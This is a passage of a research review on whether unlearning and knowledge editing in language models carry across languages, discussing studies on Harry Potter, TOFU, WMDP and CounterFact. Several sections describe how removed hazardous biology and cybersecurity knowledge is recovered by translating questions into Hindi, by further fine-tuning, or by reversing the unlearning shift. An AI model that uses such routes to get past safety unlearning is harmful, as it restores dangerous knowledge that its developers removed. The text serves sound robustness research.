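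### Real books and real people

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that tests with translated prompts have found single-language unlearning "fundamentally insufficient" for multilingual models. Very few such tests have examined knowledge from pretraining, and some of those suggest the opposite.

In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich describe the best-known case, a version of Llama 2 that they trained to forget the world of Harry Potter. Their method replaces names and terms from the books with generic ones, records what the model would predict for the altered text, and trains it to make the same predictions for the original text. The model's "familiarity" score, which measures how much its continuations of a passage draw on the books, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Eldan and Russinovich had no access to Llama 2's training data, and suggested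 that the knowledge that remained came from sources outside the books, such as text about merchandise and the theme park.

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the same model with prompts in Spanish and Russian. It still showed less familiarity than the original Llama 2, which they took as a sign that the forgetting carried over. But the original model did much worse in those languages than in English, so it had less familiarity to lose. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied the method again and found that familiarity fell by 92 percent in English (from 0.533 to 0.044) and 94 percent in Spanish (from 0.683 to 0.040).

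The two studies share five authors, but their baselines differ. In the second, the original Llama 2 scored higher in Spanish than in English, so the measure evidently depends a lot on the prompts and the scoring. Still, a drop of more than 90 percent is too large to dismiss, and at first sight it looks like good evidence for shared storage.

However, the knowledge was still there. When Lynch and colleagues asked short trivia questions about Harry Potter, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. For easy questions, the probes identified the right answer as accurately in the unlearned model as in the original. They argue that the familiarity score makes this unlearning method look especially effective, because a model needs to write words from the books to score highly, and the method trains it not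 to. The avoidance of those words may be what carried over to Spanish. A trivia test in Spanish would be more informative than another familiarity score.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, checked more carefully which facts the model had learned. They chose 100 people with little-read Wikipedia pages and excluded celebrities, because facts about celebrities appear in too many documents. They kept only questions that Llama 2 could answer without seeing the page, and only people about whom it could answer at least four, which left 476 questions. Their method extends the Harry Potter one by averaging the model's predictions over 20 substitute names, so that the model learns to respond as if the person were unfamiliar. Afterwards, the model responded to more than 90 percent of the questions by indicating that the information was unavailable.

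They compared this with several other methods, including gradient ascent and NPO. With most of them, forgetting also held when the questions were in Spanish or French, or used another name for the person. The Spanish and French results could again be explained by the model learning to decline whenever a name appears. The results for other names count against the simplest version of this explanation, although two names for one person often share a surname.

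Llama 2's pretraining may explain the transfer in both cases. Most of its training text was in English, so it probably learned much of what it knew about Harry Potter and these people from English documents. Unlearning in English then resembles removing a fact in the language it was taught in, which in *μ²-Bench* could also eliminate many of the right answers in languages where the fact wasn't taught. A model with more balanced training data might behave differently, especially for someone like Wattenbach, who probably appears in a lot of German text.

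### Hazardous knowledge

The WMDP benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. *ICCU* (2026) explains that much of the knowledge they test overlaps with pretraining data, so researchers can apply unlearning to a released model without teaching it anything first.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, report the most relevant test in other languages. They removed either biology in general or the WMDP subjects from two models with 7 to 8 billion weights, Zephyr and Llama 3. They used RMU and a second method, LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model on other text. They then asked the questions again in many forms, including translations into 11 languages, and published only the result for the form that gave each unlearned model its highest score. That form was a translation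 in five of twelve cases. The next table shows those five, in percent.

| Model and method | Subject | Original, in English | Unlearned, in English | Unlearned, translated | Right among translated questions it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, RMU | General biology | 65 | 10 | 30 | 31 |
| Zephyr, LLMU | WMDP biology | 66 | 19 | 25 | 33 |
| Zephyr, RMU | WMDP biology | 66 | 15 | 29 | 32 |
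| Llama, LLMU | WMDP biology | 71 | 3 | 37 | 49 |
| Llama, LLMU | WMDP cybersecurity | 47 | 1 | 18 | 47 |

The 1,750 percent increase in the last row is the most striking number in the study, but it only brings the translated score to 18 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. A model can score below the guessing level when it gives no usable answer, which counts as wrong. The researchers looked for versions of the models that scored under 20 percent in English. A model that had lost the knowledge but still tried to answer would score about 25 percent, so this rule favored models that had stopped answering.

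The fourth row is the clearest case. We calculate from the published figures that, after unlearning in English, Llama answered about 5 percent of the biology questions in English but about 77 percent in Hindi. It got 49 percent of those Hindi answers right, nearly twice the guessing level, so a lot of knowledge was still available in Hindi.

This still isn't good evidence for a separate Hindi copy. The unlearned model answered only a few of the English questions, but it got 59 percent of those right, which suggests that the knowledge was still available in English. When Doshi and Stickland trained the unlearned models further on ordinary web text, all four that had unlearned the WMDP subjects returned to roughly their original English scores. Unrelated text is very unlikely to have retaught them so much specialized biology, so unlearning must have suppressed the knowledge without removing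 it. Asking in Hindi avoided a change in how the model responded to English questions.

We also can't tell how much unlearning suppressed the models' knowledge in Hindi, because the study doesn't give the original models' scores in the other languages. Suppose that scoring no better than guessing means having no access to the knowledge. The unlearned Llama's 37 percent in Hindi would then mean that it kept about four fifths of its access if the original would have scored 40 percent, but less than a third if the original would have scored 65 percent. The study publishes only the best of many tests, which makes the leaks look even larger and hides languages where forgetting may have carried over well.

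The Harry Potter and WMDP experiments used different methods, measures, subjects and languages, so we can infer little about storage just from the fact that forgetting spread to Spanish in one and not to Hindi in the other. In both cases, other tests found that the knowledge was still in the model. All the models in these experiments are small, with at most 8 billion weights, and larger ones may share either more or less between languages.

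### Counting the language versions of a fact

Open training data would make this kind of experiment far more decisive, because researchers could search the text for each fact and sort the facts by the languages in which they appear. Choi and colleagues list how much text in each language went into BLOOM, from 485 gigabytes of English to 0.24 gigabytes of Swahili, but these totals don't show how many Swahili documents mention that Paris is the capital of France.

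Researchers could then choose facts that the model gets right in both English and Hindi, including some that appear only in English documents and some that appear in both languages. After removing all these facts in English to the same degree, they would test the model on them in Hindi. If the model has one record of each fact and unlearning erases it, the Hindi answers should disappear equally in both groups. If the model stores a separate copy for each language, Hindi answers should survive mainly for the facts that also appeared in Hindi documents.

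Those facts could still survive better because the model had practice with the people in Hindi, not because it stored a second copy. A third group of facts could separate the two explanations if they appeared only in English but were about people whom Hindi documents often mention for other reasons. If these facts survived as well as those with Hindi versions, practice would be the better explanation. If they disappeared along with the facts about people whom only English documents mention, that would favor separate copies.

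Counting the documents that state a fact is hard because a search has to find paraphrases and names in other scripts, and a model may infer a fact that no document states. Researchers who trace facts through training data without unlearning have faced the same problems. Open data would also let unlearning researchers pretrain a small model without the documents in question, which would give these experiments the retain-only model they now lack.

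## Where in the network forgetting acts

If a model stops answering Turkish questions about a fact, it may have lost the fact or only the steps for retrieving it, and researchers can't tell which from its answers alone. Some have therefore looked inside unlearned models, and others have changed chosen parts of a model to see in which languages it can no longer recall the fact.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, of which Qwen2.5-7B has 28 and Llama 3.1 8B has 32. At every layer it holds a list of several thousand numbers for each token, which researchers call a hidden state. Each layer adjusts the hidden states from the layer below, and the model picks its next token from the hidden state at the top. A common way to compare two hidden states, $a$ and $b$, is cosine similarity:

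$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, as (3, 4) and (6, 8) do, and 0 when they are at right angles, as (3, 4) and (4, −3) are. Even unrelated questions tend to have quite similar hidden states, so a change in the value between layers or models is more informative than any single value.

### What ordinary unlearning changes

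Xiang and colleagues gave Qwen a question about a forgotten author in English and in translation and compared the two hidden states at the last token of the prompt. In the model taught in English, the two states stayed similar through most of the layers and separated sharply only near the top, where the model prepares to write in Chinese, German, Russian or Turkish. Telling the model to answer in English removed much of that gap.

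Unlearning in English barely changed this pattern in the early and middle layers. The researchers also compared the hidden states for each question before and after unlearning, this time in the language the model was taught in. The states were almost the same through the first two thirds of the layers, with a slightly larger change for Chinese, and then diverged. Xiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning leaves the space that the languages share largely intact and mainly alters how the model turns an answer into words.

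The measurement doesn't fully support this. As the researchers point out, similar hidden states don't prove that a model is retrieving the same fact. They also looked only at the last token of the question. A model may look up a fact while it processes the author's name and move it to the last token only in later layers. In that case, the last token would look normal until those layers even if unlearning had erased the fact, so a late change is consistent with erasure as well as suppression.

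Xiang and colleagues also compared the unlearned model with the original Qwen, which had never seen any of the invented authors. They expected successful unlearning to bring the two close together on questions from the forget set, but the unlearned model stayed about as far from the original as the fine-tuned model was. This distance is weak evidence of whether the two forgotten authors are gone, because a retain-only model, fine-tuned on just the 198 authors to be kept, would probably also be far from the original. The original Qwen had not learned about those 198 authors and had no practice with this kind of question.

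The recovery experiment by Xiang and colleagues is much better evidence. They found that unlearning shifts the hidden states in a fairly general way, and they estimated this shift from English questions about authors outside the forget set. Reversing it restored about 50 percent of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90 percent in Gemma, while a random shift of the same size restored far less. The estimate contained nothing about the forgotten authors, so the answers must have come from the model's weights. Unlearning had suppressed at least that much of the knowledge without erasing it.

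The researchers tuned the settings on the forget set itself to find out the most an attacker could recover, so the percentages are best cases for this technique. Tuning can inflate a score, but it can't add facts such as an author's birthplace to the model, so the recovered answers are still evidence of suppression. The half that stayed lost in Qwen is harder to interpret. Unlearning may have erased it, or this reversal method may be unable to recover it.

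Reversing the English shift also restored some of the lost answers in the other four languages, most of all in Chinese. When the researchers estimated the shift from Chinese questions instead, Qwen's recovery scores ranged from 38 percent in Russian to 68 percent in English. The result doesn't depend on training the model to say "I don't know". Gradient ascent and NPO don't reward refusals, and Gemma's best recovery scores were 42 to 81 percent after gradient ascent and 51 to 69 percent after NPO.

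The change that makes a model withhold an answer seems to be partly the same in every language, which would help explain why forgetting spreads between languages. The model could still store several copies of a fact, because one general tendency to withhold answers could apply to all of them.

### Seven versions of the same facts

Lizzo and Heck changed the weights directly. They translated TOFU from English into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and added Hindi and Chinese in Roman letters, for seven versions in all. They used Llama 2, 3 and 4, three Mistral models (Mistral, Mixtral and Magistral) and the multilingual model Aya 23. They tried to make each model forget 20 authors, and compared their own method, UNLEARN, with six others, including gradient ascent, NPO and FLAT.

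Lizzo and Heck count forgetting as successful when TOFU's p-value is above 0.1. Their January paper defines this score as a comparison with the "original model", but that can't be what they calculated. Under that definition, a model that had forgotten nothing would get a perfect score, yet nearly all their models score far below one in a billion before unlearning. They must have compared each model with a retain-only model, as TOFU requires and as their October follow-up describes.

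The January paper also doesn't state which language the facts were taught in, but the scores before unlearning suggest they were taught in every language. Aya 23 differed from the retain-only model almost as clearly in Hindi (p around $10^{-20}$) as in English (p around $10^{-23}$). A model taught only in English would probably recall much less in Hindi, and the difference would be harder to detect. Lizzo and Heck also write that Llama 2 and Mistral "overfit to the information learned in unknown languages", which implies that they trained these models on Spanish. Their results therefore belong with the results for facts taught in every language, where separate copies are most likely.

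The table gives the p-values for Aya 23 after UNLEARN. Anything above 0.1 counts as a success.

| Removed in | English | Spanish | Italian | Hindi | Hindi, Roman letters | Chinese | Chinese, Roman letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.315 | 0.248 | 0.263 | 0.040 | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.153 |
| Spanish | 0.192 | 0.272 | 0.178 | 0.001 | 0.065 | <0.001 | 0.083 |
| Italian | 0.229 | 0.183 | 0.291 | 0.004 | 0.052 | <0.001 | 0.066 |
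| Hindi | 0.008 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.194 | 0.156 | – | – |
| Hindi, Roman letters | 0.134 | 0.064 | 0.034 | 0.178 | 0.210 | – | – |
| Chinese | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | – | – | 0.124 | 0.085 |
| Chinese, Roman letters | 0.086 | 0.064 | 0.039 | – | – | 0.116 | 0.184 |

Lizzo and Heck describe the cross-lingual forgetting as strong, but only 12 of the 34 pairs of different versions pass, and English, Spanish and Italian account for half of those. Forgetting in English reached Hindi and Chinese in Roman letters but not in their own scripts. Llama 3 showed the same split for Hindi (0.174 in Roman letters and 0.040 in its own script). The researchers infer from this that part of a model's representation of a fact is tied to the script.

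A low score is difficult to interpret because a model can fail the test either if it retains the facts or if unlearning has damaged it. Gradient ascent in English ruined Llama 3, and its p-value fell to $10^{-22}$, lower than before unlearning. That drop reflects the damage rather than better retention of facts about the authors. Many of the failures in the table also come with damage. Unlearning in Italian lowered Aya's usefulness in Hindi from 0.39 to 0.14, and unlearning in English lowered it in Chinese from 0.27 to 0.15. The table doesn't show whether the facts survived in Hindi and Chinese script or those languages simply suffered more damage.

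The same problem affects the comparison with other methods. Lizzo and Heck say that most of these fail to remove facts outside the unlearning language. But in Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23, none of the six competing methods passed even when the unlearning and the test were both in English, so their failure in Spanish is not evidence about transfer between languages. For example, unlearning in English with gradient difference lowered Llama 3's usefulness in Spanish from 0.59 to 0.05, which left the model barely able to do anything in Spanish, including reveal a fact. Some methods also did worse with larger forget sets. NPO passed easily in English when the model had to forget 2 authors (0.79) or 10 (0.63) and failed with 20 (0.03), but the cross-lingual tests used only the set of 20.

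Lizzo and Heck found that forgetting transferred between the two scripts of Hindi in both directions in Aya, whereas Skow and colleagues found weak transfer. Skow and colleagues used other methods and changed the script of only the questions, while Lizzo and Heck romanized the whole data set. The Llama results don't settle the matter, because the tables disagree about Llama 4. For unlearning in romanized Hindi and testing in Devanagari, one table gives a score of 0.285, which is above the threshold, and two others give 0.085, which is below it.

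### Unlearning in several languages together

Lizzo and Heck also removed the facts in all the language versions except one and tested the remaining one. They report that this caused better forgetting in every held-out version than unlearning in a single language did. This is true for Llama 4, where the Spanish score was 0.423 after joint unlearning and 0.218 after unlearning in the best single language other than Spanish. But in Aya, the joint score for Spanish was 0.165, below the 0.248 from unlearning in English alone.

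If the model stored a strictly separate Spanish copy of each fact, training on the other versions should have left that copy in place, so the Llama 4 result counts against separate storage. The test is less strict for Hindi and Chinese. For example, when the researchers left out Hindi in Devanagari, they apparently still trained on Hindi in Roman letters. Joint training also shows the model more examples of each fact, and Lizzo and Heck didn't test whether the same number of examples in one language would work as well.

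They also conclude that newer models make cross-lingual unlearning easier. In the Mistral family, Magistral scores 0.010 higher than Mixtral in all nine combinations of English, Spanish and Italian. Separate experiments on two models would be very unlikely to give the same difference nine times, and the paper does not explain it. In the Llama family, most scores rose from Llama 3 to Llama 4, but the score for English to romanized Hindi fell from 0.174 to 0.095 and no longer passed.

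### Removing the part that languages share

*UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2024) describes a three-step method, UNLEARN, for removing whole skills such as arithmetic. The first step looks for the weight directions that a task uses. The researchers randomize the weights in a copy of the network, then train it on the task one layer at a time while keeping every other layer fixed. They force each layer's weight matrix $T$ to be the product of two thin matrices, which limits it to a few directions (16 in their experiments).

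The second step protects related tasks. Take $v$ as one of the directions for the task to be removed and $u_1, \dots, u_N$ as the directions of a task to be kept. The method subtracts from $v$ whatever it has in common with them:

$$v' = v - \sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{v\cdot u_j}{u_j\cdot u_j}\,u_j$$

If $v = (3, 4)$ and the only direction to protect is $u = (1, 0)$, then $v' = (0, 4)$. The third step rebuilds a matrix $T'$ from these trimmed directions and subtracts it from the model's real weights, giving $W - T'$.

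In Llama 2 70B, removing the ability to solve school mathematics problems without the protective step also lowered the score on plain arithmetic from 0.99 to 0.63. With the step, arithmetic stayed at 0.96 while the score on the mathematics problems fell from 0.48 to 0.09. When the researchers tried to remove arithmetic while protecting the mathematics problems, arithmetic fell only to 0.83. The researchers suggest that the directions for arithmetic lie mostly inside those for the harder problems, so protecting the harder problems leaves almost nothing to subtract.

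It isn't obvious why the directions found in a randomized copy in the first step should match the place where the real model keeps a fact, and the results don't settle this. Two networks that start from different random weights can learn the same task with quite different weights. The method's success in English suggests that the directions match well enough to disrupt the facts, but it doesn't show that the facts are stored there.

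In their multilingual study, Lizzo and Heck found a set of directions for each language and split it into a part shared by all the languages and a remainder at right angles to it. After they removed the shared part, the model passed the forgetting test in every language and its general usefulness stayed high. Removing one language's remainder let the model pass in that language, but modestly reduced its usefulness there and left the other languages almost unchanged. They take this as causal evidence that a shared core holds most of a fact, with smaller additions for each language.

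Some of this result follows from how Lizzo and Heck made the division. The shared part consists of directions that every language uses, so removing it should affect every language, and each remainder excludes those directions by definition. It was less predictable that removing the shared part would spare other knowledge, or that one remainder would be enough to make a language fail. Lizzo and Heck publish these results only as a chart and report no comparison with removing an equally large set of random directions, so it is hard to know how much of the effect comes from the size of the change.

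The result for the remainders also fits the third view of storage better than the paper's own interpretation. If the shared core holds the fact and the Hindi remainder is a small addition, removing the remainder should leave most of the fact available in Hindi. Instead, the model passed the forgetting test in Hindi. This would happen if the model needed both a common record and a Hindi-specific step to reach it, because breaking either one would make the fact unavailable in Hindi.

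Separate copies of the facts in each language could produce the same pattern. Each set of directions comes from training on questions about the forgotten authors, and to answer these the model must recognize the author as well as recall the fact. If the shared part handles recognition and each remainder contains a copy of the answers, removing the shared part would affect every language, while removing a remainder would affect only one. Researchers could test this by removing the Hindi remainder and then asking in Hindi for an answer in English, which would show whether the model can still read the question and reach the fact.

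In the October follow-up, Lizzo and Heck say that the cross-lingual failures they found with UNLEARN may differ in size with other methods. Their warning that a model can pass one test and still reveal the facts in another way also applies to removing the shared part.

### Training a single layer

Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, asked whether forgetting spreads better if training can change only one well-chosen layer. Their method, MUTE, looks for layers where the languages are most alike. For each layer it takes the same questions in two languages and tabulates how similar the questions are to one another in each language. A measure called centered kernel alignment then compares the two tables, and gives 1 when they have the same pattern. A second score checks whether a layer groups text by language:

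$$\text{LRDS} = \overline{\text{sim}}(\text{same language}) - \overline{\text{sim}}(\text{different languages})$$

Both averages are over pairs of texts with different meanings. If pairs of unrelated German sentences have an average similarity of 0.60 and unrelated German and Hindi pairs average 0.59, the score is 0.01, and language has little effect on the layer's representations. MUTE selects layers with above-average alignment and a score close to the lowest in the model. These are layers 8 to 23 in Llama 3.1 8B, 5 to 22 in BLOOM and 19 to 24 in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers set a different cutoff for "close" in each model after looking at the curves.

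Each model was fine-tuned on exam questions in all the test languages, then trained to forget high-school chemistry while keeping history and law. The unlearning examples were only in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The other languages are German, French, Hindi and Italian. The next table gives Llama's average accuracy in percent after unlearning with RMU, according to which layer the training could change.

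| Layer changed | Chemistry, unlearning languages | Chemistry, other languages | History and law, unlearning languages | History and law, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 73 | 69 | 52 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 47 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 62 | 32 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 65 | 47 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 67 | 50 |
| 30 | 77 | 72 | 69 | 52 |

Changing layer 9 or 16 removed chemistry knowledge in all seven languages and did little other damage. The choice of languages used for unlearning hardly mattered, since German, French and Italian gave almost the same result. By contrast, gradient ascent on every layer with English examples lowered chemistry scores from 86 to 28 percent in English but left them at 43 to 55 percent in the other languages. With Hindi examples, the Hindi score fell from 64 to 2 percent and the other six changed by less than one point, even though gradient ascent normally disturbs much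 of the network.

In Li and colleagues' table, chemistry disappeared in every language whether training changed layer 2, 4, 9 or 16. The choice among those layers affected how much other knowledge was damaged, and that effect depended on the method. With SimNPO, changing a layer near the bottom reduced chemistry to 0.7 percent and left history and law at 55 percent, compared with 59 percent both before unlearning and after changing layer 9. These results support a narrower claim than Li and colleagues' conclusion that the depth of the change determines whether forgetting spreads.

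The rule for choosing layers also did poorly in Qwen. Unlearning at layer 19, which MUTE selected, left average chemistry accuracy at 16 percent across 12 languages. Unlearning at layer 12, which is outside the selected range, left it under 2 percent, with only slightly lower accuracy on history and law (12 percent compared with 13). In Qwen at least, the layers where the languages' representations are most alike were not the best place to remove knowledge from all of them.

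### Whether a targeted layer erases the knowledge

Li and colleagues argue that MUTE removes knowledge from the model rather than just blocking the output. Their evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the hidden state of a middle layer to see what the model would answer if it stopped there. On this measure, fine-tuned Llama gave the right chemistry answers in English an average probability of 29 percent before the change to layer 9 and 1.5 percent after it.

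However, Llama's figure before any fine-tuning was 23 percent. If this original model stands in for the missing retain-only model, residual access is about −3.4, a very large overshoot. RMU trains the hidden states for chemistry questions to match a random target, so it isn't surprising that the logit lens can't read an answer from them. The weights might still contain chemistry knowledge that the model can't use because its hidden states are scrambled. Further training on unrelated text might bring that knowledge back, as it did for the hazardous subjects in the previous section.

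The test scores also suggest an overshoot. Guessing among the four options would give about 25 percent, but the unlearned Llama got 0 to 2 percent. The original Llama got only 3 to 12 percent, probably because it often failed to answer in the expected format. Fine-tuning may have taught it that format as much as it taught it chemistry.

Chemistry is also a whole subject, very different from history and law, so a model can satisfy the training objective by recognizing chemistry questions and disrupting the later steps, without changing any particular fact. The forgetting would carry over to German and Hindi if those languages share the recognition step with English. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the languages share some of the processing that leads to an answer, but weak evidence that they share the stored facts. A fairer test would have the model forget the answers to half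 of the chemistry questions and keep the rest, so that recognizing the subject would not be enough.

### Late layers and shared layers

Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning acts mainly in late layers, while Li and colleagues found that changing a late layer has almost no effect. Both findings can be true because the two groups measured different things. Xiang and colleagues let training change every weight and then recorded where the hidden states moved. A small change to the weights of layer 10 can grow as it passes through the layers above, and so become visible only near the top. Li and colleagues controlled where the weights could change, and layer 30 of 32 may leave too few layers above it for a change there to have much effect.

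The two groups also describe some of the same layers of Qwen2.5-7B differently. Xiang and colleagues found that hidden states began to diverge about two thirds of the way up, around layer 19 of 28, and they describe the layers from there on as the ones that put answers into a particular language. By Li and colleagues' measures, layers 19 to 24 are the least tied to any language. The difference may come from the measurements, since one group compared individual questions at their last token and the other compared patterns across many questions. A layer's depth alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether unlearning changed a shared fact or a language-specific step.

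Researchers disagree about whether unlearning erases facts or only suppresses them. Xiang and colleagues recovered much of what their models had seemed to lose, whereas Li and colleagues and Lizzo and Heck believe that their own methods remove the knowledge. Trying the same reversal on models unlearned with MUTE or UNLEARN would test this directly. If the facts came back in every language, these targeted methods would also be suppressing them, only more evenly across languages. If the facts came back in some languages but not others, that would be the first good evidence from these methods that part of how a model stores a fact is specific to a particular language.

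## Evidence that does not use unlearning

A fact can survive unlearning in Hindi because the training was too narrow or stopped too early. In either case, we can't infer from its survival how the model stores facts. Other researchers have studied storage without trying to remove anything. Some change a fact in one language and check whether it also changes in other languages, and some control how often a fact appears in each language in the pretraining data. Others compare a model's answers across languages or examine its layers while it answers.

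### Changing a fact instead of removing it

Knowledge editing replaces a model's answer with a new one. For example, researchers might edit a model with an English statement that Carl Sagan worked at the BBC, then ask it in Spanish where Sagan worked.

Editing a fact is a stricter test of transfer than removing one. Almost any response except the right answer counts as forgetting, so a refusal, gibberish or a reply in the wrong language can look like transfer. An edit made in English has transferred to Spanish only if the model gives one particular answer that it was never trained on in Spanish, and neither damage to the model nor a tendency to refuse will produce that answer. Successful transfer of an edit is therefore better evidence that the two languages share something. Failed transfer is harder to interpret, because an edit may leave the old fact in the weights and only override it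 for English questions.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, made edits in English and tested them in German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B and three related methods, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. All three methods treat part of a layer as a lookup table. The model turns the subject of a question into a list of numbers called a key, $k$, and a weight matrix $W$ turns the key into another list that carries the answer. ROME first finds the change $r_1$ to this second list that would make the model give the new answer in English. It then makes the smallest change to $W$ that adds $r_1$ when the English key $k_1$ appears:

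$$\Delta W = r_1\,\frac{k_1^\top C^{-1}}{k_1^\top C^{-1}k_1}$$

The matrix $C$ describes the keys of ordinary text and helps protect other facts. If a Hindi question about the same subject produces the key $k_2$, the edit adds only $\alpha r_1$, where

$$\alpha = \frac{k_1^\top C^{-1}k_2}{k_1^\top C^{-1}k_1}.$$

The Hindi question gets the whole edit if $\alpha$ is 1 and none of it if $\alpha$ is 0. Verma and colleagues also found the change $r_2$ that an edit made directly in Hindi would need. This change has one part along $r_1$ and another at right angles to it. An English edit can't supply the second part, however large $\alpha$ is.

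The table gives Llama's results on CounterFact, a collection of false facts for editing experiments. Each score is the percentage of facts for which the new answer became more probable than the old one. The last two columns are for ROME.

| Test language | AlphaEdit score | ROME score | $\alpha$ | Right-angle part, relative to $r_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97 | 51 | 1 | 0 |
| German | 90 | 73 | 0.21 | 0.91 |
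| Hindi | 59 | 50 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Urdu | 54 | 47 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Chinese | 58 | 34 | 0.09 | 0.97 |

AlphaEdit's edits nearly always transferred to German. The scores of 54 to 59 in the other languages may mean almost no transfer, because a model that can't recall a fact in Hindi could choose the new answer over the old one about half the time before any editing. ROME's edits often failed even in English, so its low scores in other languages are weak evidence about transfer.

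The right-angle part is as large for German, where edits transfer well, as it is for Hindi, where they don't, so it can't explain the difference between those languages, although Verma and colleagues conclude that it is the main obstacle. The values of $\alpha$ fit the difference better. But when the researchers trained Llama to make its keys more alike across languages, $\alpha$ rose from 0.21 to 0.86 in German while ROME's score fell from 73 to 61. In Hindi, $\alpha$ rose to 0.62 and the score stayed at 50. The scores for Urdu and Chinese improved by 13 and 6 points.

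The right angles may also arise because an edit in Hindi has to produce a Hindi word and an edit in English an English one. The two changes would therefore differ even if both languages used the same record. The same explanation applies to *CLM-Bench* (2026), which found that the edit for one language has almost no overlap with the edit for another, and that an edit made in two languages together is close to the sum of the two separate edits. These results show what an edit adds to a model, which may be quite different from how the model stored the original fact. Verma and colleagues say that their results don't rule out shared representations, and that the layers they edited need not be where the model retrieves facts.

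Other methods may also transfer better. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025), the source of the Carl Sagan example, reports that edits made in one language with the LangEdit method can reach other languages.

The German result is hard to explain if the model keeps a strictly separate copy of each fact for each language, since nobody edited a German copy. It matches Xiang and colleagues' finding that removing facts from Qwen in English had a large effect on German and none on Chinese. For distant languages, we can't tell from editing whether the model has a second copy or reaches a shared record by another path.

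### Whether pretraining merges versions of a fact

Experiments that control the training data address the question more directly. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 2 million weights on thousands of invented facts about where and when people were born and died. They wrote these facts in two artificial languages, whose sentence templates had no words in common but were filled with the same names, cities and years. Some facts appeared in the training data in both languages and the rest in only one.

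Every model scored above 99 percent on new wordings of the facts in the language it had read them in. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 percent. The answers were spelled the same in both languages, so the failures can't have come from translating them. Models of the same design can evidently share facts across languages or keep them separate, depending on the data.

How well models transferred facts between languages depended on an early stage of training. In models that later transferred facts badly, sentences in the same language developed similar hidden states regardless of the facts they stated. Blum and colleagues suggest that this happens when language is easy to recognize and helps to predict the answer. For example, if Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often, a model can use the language to improve its guesses about birthplaces before it has learned where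 anyone was born.

They tested both conditions. Transfer improved when they added new facts so that each city and year appeared equally often in the two languages, even though none of the added facts appeared in both. It also improved when they made the languages harder to tell apart by feeding the model single characters instead of whole words. Writing one of the languages in capital letters reversed some of this improvement. One model transferred years perfectly but not cities, so transfer can differ between kinds of fact within a single model.

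Gaber and colleagues, whose experiment with two copies of English came up in the discussion of scripts, used real languages and much larger models. They inserted 2,048 invented facts into the pretraining text, such as one about a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages, always in varied wording. They then fitted the accuracy on questions in language $A$ to the number of mentions in each language:

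$$\text{acc}_A = a + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

The ratio $100 \times \beta_B/\beta_A$ is the value of a foreign mention as a percentage of a native one. The table gives the average of both directions. Ratios below zero come from noise and mean that nothing transferred.

| Languages | Model size | Value of a foreign mention |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9% |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9% |
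| English and Russian | 360 million | 1.9% |
| Two copies of English with different token numbers | 360 million | −2.6% |
| English and Arabic in Latin letters | 360 million | −0.3% |
| English and Arabic, with English words substituted one by one | 360 million | 12.6% |

At 0.9 percent, a model needs about 110 mentions in the other language to gain as much as it would from one native mention. Spelling Arabic in Latin letters made no difference, but replacing each Arabic word with an English word of the same meaning did, even though the word order and grammar stayed Arabic. So the barrier seems to be that the two languages share no tokens that mean the same thing in both. With the two copies of English, the value reached 83 percent once matching tokens shared half their internal representation.

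These results are the best evidence for the separate-copies view, but I don't think they are conclusive. The models were trained on equal amounts of two languages, whereas English dominates the training data of many real models. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) found that models trained on two copies of English shared more between them when one copy was much more common than the other, although the benefit of this imbalance was less clear for English and French.

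A low score also doesn't distinguish a fact that is missing in Arabic from one that Arabic questions can't reach. The data might help separate the two. If a thousand English mentions have already created a record, 20 Arabic mentions might be enough to connect Arabic questions to it, and they should then help more than 20 Arabic mentions of a fact that is new to the model. The experiment includes both kinds of fact, but the formula adds the two languages' contributions, so it can't show whether mentions in one language make mentions in the other more useful.

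### Real facts that a language never mentions

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) used 500 real facts, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton, instead of invented ones, which are obscure by design. They took a model with 572 million weights that had been trained on English and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, mixed with some English to preserve what it had learned. For some versions of the model, they first removed sentences about the 500 facts from the Persian text. They then tested whether each version could pick the right answer from five similar ones.

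| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| All of it | 46.6% |
| No sentences with both the subject and the answer | 40.0% |
| No sentences that name the subject | 32.4% |
| A similar amount removed at random, with the facts left in | 47.2% |

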